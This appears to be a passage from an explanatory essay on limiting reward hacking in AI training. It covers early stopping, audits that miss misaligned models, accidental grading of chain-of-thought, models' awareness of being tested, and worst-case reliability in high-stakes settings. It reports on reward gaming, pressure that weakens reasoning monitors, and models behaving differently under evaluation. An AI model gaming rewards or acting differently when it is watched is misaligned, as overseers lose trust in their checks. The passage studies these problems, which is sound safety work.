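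Limiting the optimisation has the most evidence, though the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early, and gave no better true score at a given distance from that model. Stopping early still helps if the developer knows when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They took the answers the model gave when it could see the criteria, and measured how likely it was to give the same answers without seeing them. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the best score from the outside models, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

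But stopping early also gives up further gains. Gleave worried most about a developer who wants a model to far outperform people. The model can't learn this from human examples, so the developer has to train it for much longer, and fresh human feedback becomes too expensive.

Separation is also hard to maintain, because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed check. Suppose an audit misses a misaligned model 10% of the time, and the developer retrains after each failure without removing the cause. If the misses are independent, the chance that a misaligned version passes within ten audits is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

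Developers can also put training pressure on a checking tool by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded the written reasoning of several models during training, although it relies on that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. It found no clear damage but expects that enough pressure would cause some, and a reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI also reports that, even without such pressure, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

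### When one mistake is too many

Greenblatt's argument and several of the fault-tolerant designs depend on people being able to correct mistakes after seeing them. He limited his claim to "low-stakes" settings, in which no single mistake is disastrous. For high-stakes settings, he thought adversarial training and similar work worthwhile. He added that a reward model would be enough if it never gave a decent score to a very bad output, because a developer could use it to block such outputs before they took effect.

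An alignment plan may need worst-case reliability only for avoiding catastrophic actions, which is a narrower requirement than being right about everything. It is close to Christiano's proposed standard of "acceptable" behaviour. Gleave and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also earns 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone with stickers could waste the passengers' time, but the flaw does not reward crashing. Even a narrow requirement can be hard to meet, as Redwood Research found with its injury classifier.
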